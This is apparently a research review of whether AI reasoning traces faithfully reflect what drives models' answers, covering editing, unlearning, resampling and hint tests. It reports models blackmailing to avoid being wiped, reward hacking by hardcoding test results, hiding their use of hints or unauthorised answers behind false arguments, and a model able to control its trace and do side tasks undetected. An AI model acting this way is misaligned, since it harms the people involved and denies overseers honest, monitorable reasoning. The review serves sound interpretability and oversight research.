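An altered sentence can contradict the text around it, and the model may react to the contradiction. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) changed the activations at the words that stated a step, without changing the words themselves. Their prompts listed facts about invented names, in the form "The r of X is Y". The model had to follow a chain of two to six of these facts and write down the name it reached at each step.

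For each step, the researchers also ran a version of the problem in which that step led to a different name. They copied the activations from that name into the original run and let the model continue. If the model used the name it had written, it should follow the chain from the new name and reach one particular wrong answer. Qwen3-4B did so in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers copied the same activations to random positions. Reaching the predicted answer is much better evidence than a change in the answer alone, since damaging the computation would rarely produce that answer.

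Editing the written name instead produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its steps. Another explanation is that copying activations is a weaker intervention, because it changes them only from one layer onwards and the layers below still process the original word. When the researchers used the same method on the facts in the prompt, which the model needs in order to answer, it worked in only 83% of cases.

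The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer 68% of the time on chains of two facts and 30% on chains of six. The paper interprets this as reasoning that becomes more decorative as problems get harder, the opposite of what Jia and Mu found. But a weak model has more chances to make a mistake on a longer chain, so it might use the altered step and still miss the predicted answer.

### Measuring and training dependence on the trace

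Researchers can estimate how much an answer depends on a trace without writing any edits. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia and colleagues compare the model's probabilities for the answer $A$ when it has both the prompt $P$ and the trace $C$ with its probabilities when they block its access to the trace:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

This quantity is zero if hiding the trace makes no difference, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge. A second measure uses gradients, which indicate how much a tiny change to each token's representation would affect the model's confidence in its answer. If $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ are the total effects of the tokens in the prompt, the trace and the answer, the share that belongs to the trace is

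$$\frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues planted hints in difficult science questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these traces, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output did so in 54.3%. The gradient measure also scored Qwen3 higher, but the first measure scored it lower, so they consider the first measure unreliable. That conclusion seems premature, because mentioning a hint is a sign that a trace is complete, and by their own definitions a trace can be complete without being necessary. Comparing two models also can't establish which measure is right.

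Their training experiments are more informative. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right three quarters of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to follow the hint but rarely mentioned it. They then changed the training so that only the trace's tokens contributed directly to weight updates. The model now mentioned the hint much more often, and changing the hint's value in the trace came to affect the answer at least about as much as changing it in the prompt.

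The modified training did not stop models from taking shortcuts. In a programming task that rewarded passing a visible set of tests, models learned to write out the expected results instead of repairing the code. They did this under either training method, but their traces revealed it far more often after the modified training. A model trained on mathematics without any hints later followed wrong hints about as often under either method, but mentioned them more after the modified training. A developer could use the modified training to make a bad basis for an answer visible, but would need other means to remove it.

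Basu and Chakraborty tried to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers depend on its reasoning steps by rewarding the model when deleting a step changed its answer. They did not measure whether the steps had become more necessary after training. Such a reward could also make a model fragile, since it penalises answers that stay the same without one step because other evidence supports them.

### Erasing the stored fact

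A model can still recall the Danube's length from its weights after the figure is deleted from its trace. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to erase the stored information instead. After the model writes a trace, they take each step separately and adjust the weights to make that sentence less likely, changing only a part of each layer that is thought to store facts. They then ask the altered model the same question and have it answer without a trace.

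Under this method, a trace counts as faithful if erasing any one step changes the answer. To rule out general damage to the model, the researchers check that it still gives the same answers to 20 other questions and performs about as well on a general test. They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models, and report that erasing a key step often changed the answer.

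An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. Tutek and colleagues point out that the erasure may have failed, that the model may have had another valid route to the answer, or that the trace may have been unfaithful. They therefore treat their results as a lower bound on faithfulness, but the test could also overstate it. Making the model less likely to produce a sentence about the Danube's length might also damage a memorised comparison with the Rhine, and a check on 20 unrelated questions would probably miss this. A long trace also has more steps to erase, and so more chances for an erasure to change the answer.

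The model gives its final answer without writing a trace, so this method tests something different from a text edit. A changed answer suggests that the model uses the same knowledge to answer directly that it displays when it reasons. This is evidence that the trace shows what the model relies on, but not that writing the trace affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) combines unlearning with a test that removes the whole trace, and applies both to traces that a hint test had classed as unfaithful. Combining them is sensible because a trace can leave out a hint and still contain facts that affect the answer.

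Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, examined how far the two kinds of test agree. They trained three small models to score better on one test and measured whether their scores on others improved. Training on the unlearning test improved text-editing scores in 47 of 55 comparisons. Training on text-editing tests improved unlearning scores in 40 of 48, although the average gains were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The text-editing tests agreed less with one another, since training on one improved the score on another in only 96 of 144 comparisons, where chance would give half. A single test is therefore a poor measure of how faithful a model's traces are.

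### Influential steps and valid steps

A trace can influence an answer without being a valid argument for it. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. They trained small models from scratch using only valid traces for problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems. Of the correct answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% on those with 20 and 31.6% on those with 23.

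Slightly more than half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had correct grammar and arithmetic and were invalid only because they did not fit the problem. In one example from the paper, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. A step that should add the number of glands could add the number of manatees instead and still get the right total. The trace would be invalid, but the model might well have used that total to reach its answer.

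The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. For some models, they scrambled the words of the opening sentences into a meaningless block, which the models learned to reproduce. For others, they used traces from different problems. None of the resulting traces was valid.

| Traces used in training | Accuracy on problems with 15 operations |
|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% |
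| None | 24.7% |
| From other problems | 19.9% |

The partly scrambled traces and the traces from other problems were all invalid, so a program that checks validity would reject both kinds. But the partly scrambled traces were still very useful, probably because they contained the right names and numbers and ended with intact sentences, while the traces from other problems were useless. Puduppully and colleagues don't measure whether individual traces caused the answers, and their models have only 124 million parameters. Still, the experiments show that checking the logic of a trace can't replace altering its steps. Altering the steps can't replace checking the logic either, because a model can follow a bad argument as readily as a good one.

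### Working state or explanation?

Levy and colleagues compare a trace to notes on a whiteboard and argue that it should be understood as the working state of a computation, not as an explanation. The text only has to help the model continue its work, so it need not make sense to a reader. In an extreme case, the scrambled traces helped the models solve problems although no one could have followed them as arguments.

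One reply is that working state can also be readable. Lanham and colleagues found that rewording the trace hardly changed accuracy, though it should have destroyed any useful information held in a private code. This evidence is limited, because on most of their tests the trace had improved accuracy by less than five percentage points in the first place. The exception was algebra, where it had added 15 points.

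The experiment with invented names supports the reply more strongly. When the researchers replaced one name with another, the model usually gave the answer that followed from the new name, so it was using the names as a reader would understand them. A step that passes this test is working state. It also explains part of the answer, because it correctly identifies a result the model used, but it doesn't explain how the model obtained that result or what else influenced the answer.

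Defenders of the working-state view can respond that this was an easy case, because the prompt required the model to write each name in a fixed format. Models may not use words in their ordinary sense in long traces that they write freely. Invalid traces also became more common on longer problems, so a trace that is readable and accurate on familiar questions may not be on harder ones. These are reasons to test particular steps on particular tasks, but they don't show that a trace the model uses to work out its answer can never also explain that answer to a reader.

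## Which steps matter, and can a reader pick them out?

Resampling tests the effect of a sentence without adding text the model didn't write. Researchers cut a trace just before the sentence and have the model continue to a final answer many times, then do the same from just after it. Each continuation is called a rollout. If the two sets of rollouts tend to end in different answers, the sentence caused the difference, because the earlier text is the same in both.

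Suppose a trace about the Danube states that the Rhine is about 1,230 kilometres long. Of 100 rollouts from just before that sentence, 60 end in "yes". Of 100 from just after it, 90 do. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure such a gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers without the sentence, $p$, and with it, $q$:

$$\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31$$

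The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

When a rollout starts just before the sentence, though, the model may write the same sentence again. Bogdan and colleagues therefore drop rollouts whose replacement sentence is too similar to the original, judging similarity by embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. But a sentence giving the Rhine's length as 3,210 kilometres would probably have almost the same embedding as one giving 1,230, so the filter could remove a replacement that would change the answer. As a result, the method may understate the importance of recalled facts and numbers.

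### Plans and doubts outweigh routine calculation

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. They chose ten hard maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. The researchers ran 100 rollouts per sentence and used GPT-4o to sort the sentences by function.

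Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt changed the final answers more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations, although recall and calculation made up more than half of the text. Under forced answering, however, calculations mattered most. These results are compatible because a model that has to answer at once needs the result of the calculation. When it can keep reasoning, nearly every rollout carries out a calculation once the model has decided on it, so the answer depends more on the decision.

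One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was on track to answer 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero, so the correct answer is 19. At sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Accuracy across rollouts, which had been falling since sentence 6, then rose sharply. Forced answering did not detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet worked out that the number was 419,430, or that this takes 19 binary digits.

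The researchers also looked at attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. Some of the model's attention heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. In another test, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. Results from both methods correlated only weakly with the resampling results, at about 0.2. Bogdan and colleagues consider this reasonable agreement between noisy measures of different things, but acknowledge that a sentence's position affects the attention results and that blocking attention puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. The case for plans and doubts therefore rests mainly on the rollouts from 20 traces.

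### Content that comes back

The similarity filter checks only the sentence that directly replaces the original. A model might leave out the Rhine's length at that point and state it two sentences later. The answer would then stay the same even if the answer depended on the length.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample a sentence, then check whether its content reappears later in the rollout. Whenever a similar sentence appears, they resample again from that point. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds this takes before its content stops reappearing. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only rollouts in which the content never returns.

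The researchers applied the method to a fictional scenario in which a model reads a company's emails and learns that the company is about to wipe it and that the manager responsible is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Under the simpler measure, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. Once they excluded returning content, sentences that laid out a plan stood out as more important. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect, with divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003, and disappeared after one to four rounds.

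A reader trying to explain the blackmail might well have picked those statements. But Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't claim it settles whether self-preservation contributed to the blackmail. The emails describe the planned wipe, so they could influence the model whether or not it writes about survival.

The stricter measure also has a weakness, because rollouts in which an idea never returns are not a random sample. A model might fail to mention the Rhine's length because it misread the question. If it then answers wrongly, the cause could be the misreading rather than the missing length.

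Macar and colleagues also tested how much the source of the replacement text matters. In the blackmail scenario, they inserted sentences expressing thoughts such as doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other traces barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The contrast was weaker on maths problems, where 32% of the model's own sentences had no visible effect on the text just after them, compared with 9% of the handwritten ones. So inserting text from another source doesn't always lead researchers to underestimate a step's importance.

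In another experiment, the smaller model Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview applicants for a computing job. The researchers grouped similar sentences across hundreds of traces and measured how the chance of a "yes" changed after each kind. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because earlier text had already determined the answer. Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the chance of a "yes" by up to 7.5 percentage points. Few readers would have guessed that "So maybe he's overqualified" helped an applicant, but for four of the eight résumés it was among the five sentences that most favoured an interview. It raised the chance by only about one percentage point, which could be noise.

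### The advantage of a step

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, borrow a measure from reinforcement learning. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that a rollout from the text $s$ ends in a chosen outcome. The advantage of adding step $a$ is

$$A(s,a) = V(s \oplus a) - V(s)$$

The outcome can be either a correct answer or whatever answer the original trace reached. Most of the analyses use the original trace's answer. Unlike the divergence, advantage has a sign, so it shows whether a step moved the model towards that outcome or away from it.

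The main example from Du and colleagues is a long trace on a competition geometry problem. At step 220, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and decided to check. The probability of reaching its eventual answer, which was correct, did not change. At step 305, it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This check led it to find a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42. Du and colleagues describe the two self-checks as indistinguishable from the text alone. That is slightly too strong, because the second names a specific possible error. But a reader can't tell from either sentence whether the check will find anything.

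The researchers ran 50 rollouts from each step, enough to detect a jump from 52% to 94%. But comparing 50 rollouts with 50 others can miss changes smaller than about 28 percentage points, so they assumed the probability stays level between sudden jumps. This let them pool rollouts from neighbouring steps. They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% chance that it had shifted the probability by more than 10 points.

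These labels are quite stable. When the researchers identified consequential steps using half of the rollouts, 97–99% of those steps passed the same test on the other half. The method can still mislead when confidence builds gradually, because it may attribute the whole rise to a single step. Up to 13% of traces written with reasoning mode on showed signs of such a gradual change.

Most of the data come from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which worked through six sets of maths problems with reasoning mode off but still wrote out their steps. Du and colleagues also tested the smallest model with reasoning on. Consequential steps were rare, at about 2% of that model's steps with reasoning off and 0.5% with it on. They were more common on harder problems. In correct solutions, doubts and self-checks were the most likely steps to be consequential with reasoning off, while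 doubts and calculations were the most likely with it on. The finding in *Thought Anchors* that calculations matter less than plans and doubts may therefore not hold for every model.

### Why an essential step can have little advantage

Advantage measures how much a step raises the chance of an answer compared with what the model would probably have written anyway. Suppose a model states the Rhine's length correctly in 95% of rollouts and then always answers that the Danube is longer. In the other 5%, it states too high a figure and gives that answer only 20% of the time. Before the model states a length, its chance of giving the answer is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.96. Stating the correct length raises this to 1, an advantage of only 0.04, even though the answer is 80 percentage points more likely after the correct length than after the wrong length.

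Du and colleagues prove a general formula for this relationship. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes step $a$ next, then the difference between writing it and writing something else is

$$\frac{A(s,a)}{1-\pi(a \mid s)}$$

In the example, this is 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.8. The researchers didn't apply the formula to real traces because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same. Under their labels, the recalled length would be uninformative because it falls below the 10-point threshold, even though the answer depends heavily on it.

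The same point affects one of Du and colleagues' most striking results. They called a trace "high throughout" if they could be confident that the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from every step. Turning reasoning on raised the share of such traces from 24% to 61%. They conclude that reasoning helps by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

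The data don't support that conclusion, because the rollouts contain reasoning. The probability at the start of a trace is the model's success rate on that question when it reasons in full. A model that reliably multiplies large numbers by writing out the working will have a high probability of success before it starts, and no single line of the working will raise it much, but the model might still fail every time without the working. The rise to 61% shows that reasoning made success more dependable. Forced answering is a better test of whether a model already has its answer, because it prevents further reasoning. The 61% may also be somewhat inflated, since the researchers left out about a fifth of the reasoning traces for being too long, and those probably came from harder problems.

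A sentence can also name the basis of an answer without making that answer more likely. Du and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen3 model 100 posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly. A second version of the prompt added a hint that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong. The model gave that verdict 95% of the time with the hint and 37% without it. The hint also reduced the share of traces with a consequential step from 58% to 15%. In one trace with the hint, the probability of the final answer was close to 100% from the start, and the model mentioned the expert's opinion only near the end, when it concluded that the answer was B. A reader can learn about an important influence from that sentence, but the hint in the prompt had already taken effect.

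### Can people or models spot the important steps?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested human readers on traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for simple word problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. Eighty people with university degrees then saw the later sentence and four earlier ones, and had to choose the one whose removal had changed it. Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

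The result is weaker evidence than it seems that readers can't pick out the steps that matter. In the printed example, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option gives that distance, but the correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that filler, the model began its next sentence by saying what it should find first. This change doesn't show that the filler supported the figure of 60 metres. Participants who looked for the source of that figure would have chosen the wrong option. The test also didn't measure whether any sentence affected the final answer.

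Du and colleagues gave the task to language models, which served as judges. They showed each judge the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and asked it to estimate the step's advantage. They also trained versions of the same models, which they call critics, on the rollout results. The main tests used responses that the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote with reasoning off.

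The researchers scored each judge and critic on how well it ranked the steps, using the area under a precision–recall curve. The score would be 1 if every consequential step ranked above all the others, and about 0.02 for a random ranking. Because the labels are estimates, even ranking the steps by their true advantages would score below 1. The researchers therefore used half of the rollouts to predict labels computed from the other half, and treated the resulting score, about 0.6, as a noise ceiling. The best untrained judge, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored only 0.07 to 0.08.

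Training helped far more for traces that ended in a wrong answer than for those that ended in a correct one. The table gives the range across four critics and two sets of test questions.

| | Wrong final answer | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' ranking score | 0.18–0.32 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling for the score | About 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5% | 55–72% | 8–29% |
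| Noise ceiling for that share | 61–62% | 56–72% |

The ceilings are conservative, so one critic was able to exceed one of them. The better results on wrong answers may also overstate the critics' ability, because the consequential step in those traces was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to recognise. In correct solutions, where a reader would most want to find the consequential step, even the trained critics mostly picked the wrong steps.

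The paper suggests that the text carries little usable information about which steps matter in correct solutions. This may be partly because a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which no single trace shows. A judge could follow the geometry perfectly and still not see that the remark about point A was a breakthrough, because that requires knowing that this model would have missed the mistake in about half of its other attempts. Larger judges did better, so current frontier models might beat these scores, although making the trained critics larger helped little.

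### Predicting importance from activations

Resampling a single trace of 144 sentences, with 100 rollouts for each sentence, takes more than 14,000 rollouts. Two papers describe methods that need less computation. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimate how much each part of a trace affects the probability of the text that follows. The number of runs they need grows only in proportion to the number of parts. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that simple probes on a model's activations can predict the results of resampling without new rollouts.

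Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, defined importance differently. They studied five open reasoning models on maths problems that the models solved with a trace but almost never without one. They deleted steps that stated the answer and cut off everything after the point where the preceding text was enough to reach it. Then they removed further steps one by one, as long as the model could still answer correctly and the remaining text was not too improbable.

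Removing steps according to a gradient-based ranking, which estimates how strongly each step influenced later ones, left 18–31% of the steps on average. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the steps by reading them, 31–43% remained, which was worse than removing them in random order. The gradient ranking beat random order in nine of ten comparisons, usually by a few percentage points.

The researchers then trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, while Gemini was right at most 60% and guessing would give 50%. Each probe used only the model's activations at a step, which are computed before the model writes anything further, so those activations carry information about which steps the later reasoning will need.

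Nikankin and colleagues infer that the text alone does not reveal which steps matter, but another of their results counts against this. Probes worked about as well when a different model read the same trace and supplied the activations. That model had only the text, so the text must contain most of the information about importance, even if Gemini couldn't extract it when asked. The comparison with Gemini also favoured the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled steps while Gemini was given only instructions. The researchers left out steps of middling importance, which would have been the hardest to classify.

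A successful probe doesn't show that a model uses this information either. The probe might detect the kinds of steps that tend to matter, although simple features such as a step's length and position predicted importance much less well. Probes are still useful for choosing where to run rollouts. Scalena and colleagues also used probes to detect when a model had settled on its answer, and stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

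### Finding the evidence that decided an answer

In these experiments, the turning point in a trace was more often a decision to try another method, or a doubt that happened to be justified, than the conclusion, which usually came too late to matter. The closest equivalent in a factual search might be the model thinking of a new candidate or deciding to check a date. Someone reading a trace to learn why a model gave its answer will naturally look instead for the strongest piece of evidence or the sentence that draws the conclusion.

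Such a turning point explains why this attempt went differently from others, but that is only part of the basis of the answer. In the hexadecimal problem, the decision to convert to decimal put the model on the right path, but the calculation is the reason to believe the answer. A reader checking the answer should therefore check the calculation, even though its steps may have had little measured importance. To find out why the model sometimes answers 20, the reader should compare sentence 13 with what the model writes there in other attempts. Reading several traces on the same question can show where they diverge, and it takes a small fraction of the compute needed for full resampling.

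It is unclear how well these findings apply to searches for facts. Most of the experiments used maths problems and models with at most about 30 billion parameters. In maths, recalled facts are often standard formulas or details from the question. Nearly every rollout will state these correctly, so they are unlikely to change the outcome. But when a model tries to recall an obscure author or the tenth king of Nepal, different rollouts may produce different names. Recalled facts could then be the steps that most affect the answer, and resampling traces on such questions would test this.

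## Do models mention what swayed their answers?

Editing and resampling measure how much the sentences in a trace influence the answer, but other influences, such as a user's remark that the Danube has always seemed longer, may never appear in the trace. On ordinary questions, researchers don't know which of these other influences affected the answer. Hint tests avoid this problem because researchers add an influence themselves.

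### How a hint test works

Researchers ask a model a set of multiple-choice questions, then ask them again with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a different option. They then count how many reasoning traces mention the cue in the cases where the model switched to the cued option.

Some answers would have moved anyway, because models don't always answer a question the same way twice. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. With the cue, 200 answers move to the cued option and 40 move to one of the two remaining options. Chance therefore seems to account for about 20 moves per option, including 20 of the 200. If 90 of the 200 traces acknowledge the cue, the uncorrected rate is 45%, and the corrected rate is

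$$\frac{90}{200 - 40/2} = 50\%$$

This correction assumes that answers that change by chance spread evenly over the options and that their traces don't acknowledge the cue. The first assumption is doubtful when the cue points to the right answer, because a model that got the question wrong the first time may solve it on the second attempt without being influenced by the cue.

Even a rate of 100% would show only that the traces disclosed one known influence. The test is relevant to what Barez and colleagues call completeness, but it doesn't check whether the rest of the trace is accurate. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, also object that the test loses information because it covers only answers that change. If a professor's opinion matches the model's first answer, the model might stop searching early, and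 the test would miss this.

### From GPT-3.5 to the first reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test for modern language models in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples with the correct option always in the same position. These features shifted the answers of models such as GPT-3.5, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether reasoning models do better by comparing three of them with ordinary models. Their cues changed about 10–30% of the reasoning models' answers, compared with 1–5% by chance alone. On a question about which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders, Alibaba's QwQ correctly chose the Mississippian culture when it had no cue. When told that a Stanford professor preferred the Hohokam, it sometimes switched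 and wrote that it should respect the professor's choice. In other responses it simply stated that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders.

Another model judged whether each trace suggested that the answering model would have chosen differently without the cue. Merely repeating the cue did not count. The table gives the share of swayed answers whose traces met this standard.

| Cue | QwQ | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
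|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

No model did well when the user replied to its answer with "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" Almost none of the models that changed their answer gave the user's reply as the reason.

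Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary models do worse because developers trained them with reward models, which score the whole response for how much people would like it. When they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, it gave higher scores to the ones that left out the cue. This evidence is indirect because they used GPT-4o in place of reward models they couldn't access.

Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got less encouraging results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used several kinds of hint, some correct and some deliberately wrong. On average, Claude acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%. One group of hints included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. For that group, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%.

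Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Question difficulty might explain the extra length, because harder questions tend to produce longer traces and the models acknowledged hints less often on them.

The researchers then tried to increase acknowledgement by training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, where it would have to rely more on its trace. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing wrong options that hints pointed to. It learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios it acknowledged using the hints in less than 2% of its traces. Instead, it often argued that the wrong option was correct. After that much training, following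 the hint may have become a habit that needed no reasoning. That would explain why the traces rarely mentioned the hint, but not why they contained false arguments.

### Twelve open models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights. The models answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond without a hint, then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong option. The hints swayed 10,276 answers, not counting those from a version that only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace depended on the hint. The share of traces judged to depend on it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size.

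DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% Anthropic found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the judge was more lenient. Another reason is probably that the new test used only wrong hints. To follow a wrong hint, a model often has to abandon an answer it has already argued for, and the hint is the obvious explanation for the switch. When a hint is correct, the model's own work may lead to the same option. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

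Young did not correct for answers that changed by chance, which matters most for the weakest hints. Putting the target option first changed only 186 of 5,976 answers, and many of those may have changed by chance. The consistency hint, which told the model that it had chosen the target option in an earlier conversation, changed 650. If 186 of these also changed by chance and none of their traces acknowledged the hint, the acknowledgement rate for the other 464 would be about 50%, compared with 35.5% for all 650.

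### What counts as an acknowledgement

The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of model. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A detector that searched for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of cases. A two-stage classifier, which passed any case without such a phrase to three language models, found one in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 69.7%. The two-stage classifier and Claude Sonnet 4 differed far more on some hints than on others.

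| Hint | Swayed answers | Two-stage classifier | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The key used by an automatic grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's opinion, 883 traces passed the two-stage test but failed Claude's, and only two did the reverse. Most of the disputed traces mentioned the professor but, in Claude's judgment, did not rely on the opinion. The two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of these cases, hardly more than chance would produce. Given how often each found an acknowledgement, two unrelated classifiers would agree on 53.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

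$$\kappa = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06$$

Rankings changed too. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the two-stage classifier and seventh under Claude.

The results support the conclusion that a trace can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason, so a study has to specify which of the two it is counting. They give less support to Young's broader conclusion that acknowledgement rates are not an objective property of a model. No human labels established which classifier was more accurate. The three language models also received only the first 4,000 characters of a trace, roughly 1,000 tokens, and could have missed later acknowledgements. The phrase detector's figures are even less reliable, because its rates average about 74% across models but about 82% across hint types, although both sets of rates cover the same cases.

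### The trace and the final answer

Many users see only the final answer or a summary of the trace. A third paper on nearly the same data, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), searched the traces and final answers separately for words related to the hint. In 32.4% of cases both contained such words, in 55.4% only the trace did, in 0.5% only the answer did, and in 11.8% neither did.

Models differed widely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used hint-related words in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 final answers. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in its trace but not its answer in only 23.7% of cases. Reading the trace therefore reveals much that the answer leaves out, but this isn't good evidence of concealment, because the prompt asked for one option and an answer that is little more than a letter can't include the model's reasons.

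The keywords also make the traces look more open about the hint than they are, because words such as "source", "evaluation", "pattern" and "consistent" can easily appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons. The 11.8% figure is therefore probably too low, although the keywords could also miss a paraphrased mention of the hint, which would raise the figure.

### Reports on current models

Laboratories' recent reports on their own models rely less on acknowledgement rates. Anthropic has written in several system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, that its newer models follow hints too rarely for the old tests to be useful. For Claude Opus 4.8, it reports that the model's written reasoning reflects its later behaviour well. This is different from acknowledging what influenced an answer, since the reasoning can correctly describe what a model will do and still leave out why.

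Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no hint test among the headings of its alignment assessment, but Anthropic did test how well the model can control what its trace contains. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at this and at carrying out side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

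OpenAI now measures monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour and other properties of a model's conduct. It describes its tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as finding a "substantial decrease" for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. A few days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. These reports don't update the 25% and 39% figures from 2025.

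### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might behave differently when nobody is trying to sway it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar failure on questions without hints. They asked models both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", in separate conversations, about topics such as locations and film release dates. They excluded pairs where the same answer to both could be correct.

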